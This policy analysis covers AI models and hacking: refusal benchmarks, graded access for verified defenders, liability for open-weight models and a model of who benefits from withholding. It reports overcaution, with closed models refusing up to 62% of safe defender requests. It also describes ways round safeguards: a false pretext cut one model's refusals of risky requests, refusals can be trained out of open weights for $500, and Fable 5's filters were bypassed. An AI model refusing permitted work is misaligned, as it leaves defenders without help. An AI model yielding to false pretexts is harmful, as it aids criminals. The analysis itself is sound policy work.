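Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless. GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half of them, so it often would not help a defender look for a flaw in some code.

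Saebo and colleagues score each model's judgment by adding the share of safe requests it answers to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting one. A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses all others would score 0.733, higher than any of the ten models. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

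The remaining two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, completed 21.6% and 41.4%, respectively, of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically. Opus 4.8 also refused more of the safer proofs of concept (93%) than of the more dangerous ones (76%). In 12 cases, one of these two models refused after it had saved a working proof of concept or exploit for the user to collect.

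Of the 1,290 requests sent to each of the three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek's model refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. The three models completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check, and they were also the most useful on the safe requests.

Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from filters that the providers run around the model rather than from the model itself. This supports the fourth step in disclose.io's chain, since these filters block whole categories. It also means that a provider could relax its filter for a particular customer without retraining the model.

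Telling the models about a legitimate purpose did not help much. The researchers repeated part of the test with an added explanation, such as that the user was doing a penetration test for a client. Opus 5.5 became less willing to answer safe requests. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to as little as 20.8%, depending on the explanation, so a criminal could get more help from it by lying about the purpose.

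The figures understate how much refusals hinder authorised testers. The researchers treated every exploit request as one that a model should refuse, but the hospital's security team needs exploits to find out which of its 900 flaws matter. The figures also overstate how much refusing these requests hinders criminals, because many of the flaws came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of working exploits.

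### Access that depends on who is asking

Some developers have started to check who is making a request, because they cannot tell from the request alone whether the user has permission. Under graded access, a developer gives everyone the low-risk abilities, reserves riskier ones for vetted users, and limits the most dangerous to a few defenders, ideally people whose work protects many others, such as the maintainers of widely used software.

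OpenAI began expanding its programme in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and had released a more permissive version of its model for them. OpenAI was moving from restricting what a model can do towards verifying who uses it. Anthropic was more restrictive that month and chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview.

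An earlier version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described graded access to its models. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 to review code and write patches. Verified defenders had more precise safeguards when they analysed malware or checked whether a flaw was real. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks such as penetration testing, and its users had stronger verification and tighter account controls.

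OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need an eligible plan, a verified identity, extra account security and hardware security keys (small devices required to log in). The keys help protect vetted accounts, which would be a target for theft. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. After approval, an administrator still has to enable access before the model's answers change, and in OpenAI's coding app the user also has to turn on reduced refusals.

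In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says no leading provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. That is too strong, since OpenAI's verified tier already covered malware analysis when Hugging Face was attacked. Her point holds better for emergencies, because a company that discovers an intruder needs help right away and may not have applied for access in advance.

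Even thorough verification of a tester's identity does not show whether the target has agreed to the test. A vetted consultant could attack a company that never hired her, and a state-backed group could set up a respectable front firm. Verification does give the developer a known person to hold responsible and a reason to look harder at an account whose activity does not match its stated purpose. This helps considerably against ordinary criminals, but less against an intelligence service.

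### Researchers without an institution

The main complaint about vetting is that it favours people with employers. NIST's draft suggests releasing flaw-finding abilities to "verified organizations and developers" before other users, and disclose.io expects independent researchers to go unverified and have to wait. It sees the same preference in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models but has no similar exemption for independent researchers.

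New York's exemption is poor evidence of harm, because it lifts duties that fall on developers, and no independent researcher trains models on that scale. disclose.io itself presents it as a trend in vocabulary. The concern about access is more serious. OpenAI accepts individuals, but a test of whether someone can strengthen the wider field is easier to meet with a well-known employer than with a handful of bug reports. Eligibility rules can become narrow, as in Britain's leaked plan for a research defence open only to a small accredited group. The copyright exemption for security research depends on what researchers do, not on who employs them.

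Stricter access rules keep out more criminals, and reviewing thousands of strangers is slow and expensive, so some preference for established teams is reasonable while a model is new. That preference is harder to defend when applicants cannot find out how to qualify. disclose.io asks developers to publish what "vetted" means, so that a person without an institution can meet the standard. It also wants each state to adopt Connecticut's authorization element and add a sentence saying that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test.

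The extra sentence would have no downside for the states, and it would give a developer's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the company answers requests for exploits. But it would not require any developer to answer those requests. Researchers turned down by OpenAI would still depend on models like GLM 5.3, which refused none of the 1,290 requests and is just as available to criminals.

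## Developer liability for open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is closer to publishing a tool like Metasploit than any other way of supplying AI. The developer cannot screen users or recall copies, and its contact with users ends at release, much as Sony's ended when it sold a Betamax.

Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests may do very little to prevent misuse, even before anyone removes that training. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

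A model can also do more damage over time than a single published exploit. An exploit becomes less useful as people patch the flaw it attacks, but a model can still be used to look for others.

### How far open models trail

AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from tests on a few simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models on an index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute.

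Open models are improving quickly in absolute terms. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, because it recovered from failed approaches and kept track of the attack.

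AISI's tests of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap between hosted and open-weight models has broadly held since July, so a developer's safeguards on a hosted model give defenders roughly half a year before similar abilities are available without them.

### SB 1047 and the modified copy

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed a duty of care on the developers of such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

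California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The bill therefore covered attacks in which people directed every step, which the cyberattack wording in the state's later law, SB 53, leaves out. Victims could not have sued under SB 1047, but the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30% for later violations.

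The duty of care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that somebody else had fine-tuned (trained further). Responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. If a programmer spent $500 training the refusals out of a published model and shared the result, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm from that copy.

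Opponents objected most strongly to this part. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers would hold back if they were liable for what others did with their models, and that universities and small companies would lose the open models they build on. Meta, the largest American publisher of open weights at the time, made a similar argument. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, thought the law should regulate harmful applications, not the general technology.

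The final bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so the objection that nobody could shut down a model strangers had already downloaded did not apply. The bill also required reasonable care, not a guarantee that no copy would cause harm. The complaint about modified copies was stronger. The developer of a hosted model could have pointed to its monitoring and account checks, while the publisher of an open model would have had to rely on precautions taken before release.

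Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models.

### When somebody else changes the model

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, largely avoids the problem because it imposes no general duty to prevent harm from modified copies. Liability bills have to deal with it. The table shows who would count as the responsible developer or manufacturer if an extortionist had used the programmer's $500 copy against the lorry-parts company that lost $40 million. It leaves aside whether the company's loss qualifies.

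| Measure | When responsibility moves to the person who modified the model | The $500 copy |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The modification costs over $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Original developer |
| Product-liability model bill | The original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change, and the change caused the harm | Original developer, almost certainly |
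| AI LEAD Act | A deployer substantially modifies the system | Probably the programmer, if sharing the copy counts as deploying it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Someone substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it | Probably the programmer, if acting commercially |

The product-liability bill is the strictest towards publishers of open weights. Its exception for "substantial alteration", written by the Future of Life Institute, excludes any change that the developer knew or should have known releasing the weights would enable. Developers know that people remove refusals from open models, so the exception would almost never cover that change. To use the exception, the developer would also have to prove that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm.

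The same bill treats both the company that released the weights and any developer that materially enhanced the model as manufacturers. Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a sufficiently dangerous model, regardless of how much they spent on training. A volunteer who fine-tunes a powerful open model to find flaws in free software could therefore be liable as a manufacturer, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's focus on the largest companies.

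The European rule fits ordinary products better than AI models. A garage that alters a car's brakes should be liable for the brakes. But removing a model's refusals only exposes an ability that the developer put there, and a court might decide that this ability was the defect and had existed from the start. The programmer who removed the refusals could then avoid liability under the directive by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification had not affected.

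A better dividing line is what the modification adds. The developer should have tested before release for the possibility that a programmer would simply remove the refusals. But if the programmer spent months training the model on private exploits and gave it new abilities, the programmer is the better one to hold responsible. The $10 million threshold in SB 1047 was a rough attempt at this distinction, but it was based on money and computing power instead of the change in what the model could do.

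### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Refusals are easy to remove because the underlying ability is still there. In October 2026 Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with further training. It traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. Moonshot removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

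The company also trained a version without these cuts for comparison. It tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run commands of its choice. The results below, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), include two other models that Moonshot tested.

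| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro had gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. Most of the ability apparently came from general programming skill or from security material the filters missed.

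Removing attack data has several advantages as a standard of care. A developer can do it before release, it does not depend on monitoring users, and a court can ask for the two scores. After Moonshot's release, another large developer would struggle to argue that the precaution was impossible. But removing the data also makes the model worse at writing exploits for legitimate testers, such as a hospital's security team.

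Victims would find the standard hard to enforce because the cuts have a small effect. If another developer skipped them and an extortionist used its model against the lorry-parts company, the company would normally have to show that the cuts would probably have prevented the attack. On Moonshot's figures, they would have lowered the model's success rate by about a tenth, so the attack would probably have succeeded anyway.

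Moonshot's scores also describe the model as released, not a copy retrained on public exploits. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, it tested what adversarial fine-tuning could do. The results of that test are closer to what a court would need to know, because a criminal will use whichever copy works best.

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit, because most of that frontier is set by closed models, which the public can use only through filters. A better comparison is with what people can already download. DeepSeek's open model was slightly stronger on Moonshot's own test, which suggests that K3.1 Pro added little. But AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform at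 the level of Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's three new simulated networks. A developer could choose whichever test made its release look harmless, so a standard based on what a model adds would need someone else to choose the tests.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Liability that discourages releases is useful only if withholding a model keeps it from people who would use it to do harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this with a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model's weights, copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, or use a foreign model. Defenders spread across many organisations have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers act mainly when access is easy.

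While the developer withholds its model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. The rate for a group is written λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the model, everyone has it immediately, so the expected capability that release adds for a group at time *t* is

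q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The table gives the position after one year, assuming that q is 1 for everyone and that opportunistic attackers have no other way to get a substitute.

| Group | Rate (λ) | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
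|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |

The main result is that withholding the model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more for defenders. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publishing the model adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

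The largest gain in the table goes to opportunistic attackers, so this does not settle whether to publish. Commey therefore also accounts for the benefits of wider access, the harm from opportunistic misuse, the misuse that removable safeguards still deter, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights. Commey then compares four policies. With the baseline numbers, the best is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second, keeping the model hosted is third, and publishing with minimal restrictions is worst.

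The numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the ranking depends heavily on them. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of them. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

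Giving chosen defenders early access helps only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, the chance that they do so within a one-year window is about 70%. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance falls to 11%, and extending the window indefinitely would barely raise it. A developer that claims it acted carefully by giving defenders early access should therefore have to show how quickly those defenders installed their protections.

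The most important input for liability is the likelihood that the attacker would have obtained a comparable model anyway, which the table sets to zero. The extortionist in the factory case is probably an opportunist who would have had little chance of stealing a model from a laboratory. But once a comparable open model exists, he could download that instead, and the likelihood is no longer close to zero. The first developer to publish a model with a given level of hacking ability therefore adds far more risk than the fifth, and a sensible rule would treat them differently.

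### The industry letter and Anthropic's doubts

On 24 July, technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. Constantin counted 25 signatories at launch, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google absent (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI signed soon afterwards. Microsoft said that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

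The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that many independent teams can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026) reports their warning that restrictions would push users towards Chinese systems.

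Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect on defence, according to 葉. Anthropic also favours rules that become stricter as a model's abilities increase. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that compete with free ones.

The signatories' best example is the July break-in, when Hugging Face's responders turned to an open-weight model after hosted ones refused to help. But one good use does not outweigh every attack the same release makes possible. The responders also managed with a model that was behind the frontier, so the example supports having some capable open models more than it supports publishing every new one.

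### Publishers abroad and the companies that host their models

The strongest open-weight models for hacking come from Chinese companies, so an American liability rule might not reach them. The lorry-parts company could sue Moonshot in the United States, but collecting damages from a company based in Beijing would be difficult. The burden would fall mostly on American publishers. If they stopped releasing models, criminals and defenders could download Chinese ones instead.

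China may regulate these companies itself. Baptista reports that in October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find security flaws. The effect on Moonshot would depend on whether Chinese officials treat publishing weights as an export. US export rules exempt published software, and a similar exemption in China would keep the proposed controls from applying to open-weight releases.

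A court may find it easier to reach the companies that run open models for others. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or an ordinary criminal is likely to have. Many users of the largest open models will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can screen customers and close accounts. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes distributors, including companies that host a model for others, liable alongside developers. Liability for hosts would restore some of the control that the developer gave up, though not over smaller models or over groups that can afford their own hardware.

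Careless drafting could make this advantage harm defenders. A hosting company with American assets might respond by blocking exploit requests as broadly as the closed providers do, which would leave a hospital that cannot run a large model itself with no alternative. A host should be liable for failing to act on misuse it could detect, not simply for offering a model that rarely refuses requests.

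### Harm that nobody can undo

The best reason to treat open-weight releases more strictly than hosted ones is that they can't be undone. When Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model and train a new filter. If someone finds a new way to misuse an open-weight model, its developer can only release a better version, and criminals can keep using the old one.

A published model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find and newer models supersede it. But hospitals and factories may run old software for years, and the model remains useful against any system that nobody updates. Publishing a model gives up few options for restricting its capabilities later if people can already download an equally capable one. The risk is greater for the first model at a new level, because the developer cannot reverse the release if its tests turn out to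 be wrong.

Releasing a model's weights affects the timing of the developer's legal duties more than the size of the damages. In a negligence case, a court can consider whether a developer that hosts its model responded properly after it learned of misuse. For an open-weight developer, nearly all the care that matters comes before publication: measuring what a modified copy could do, comparing it with existing open models, and giving defenders time to prepare.
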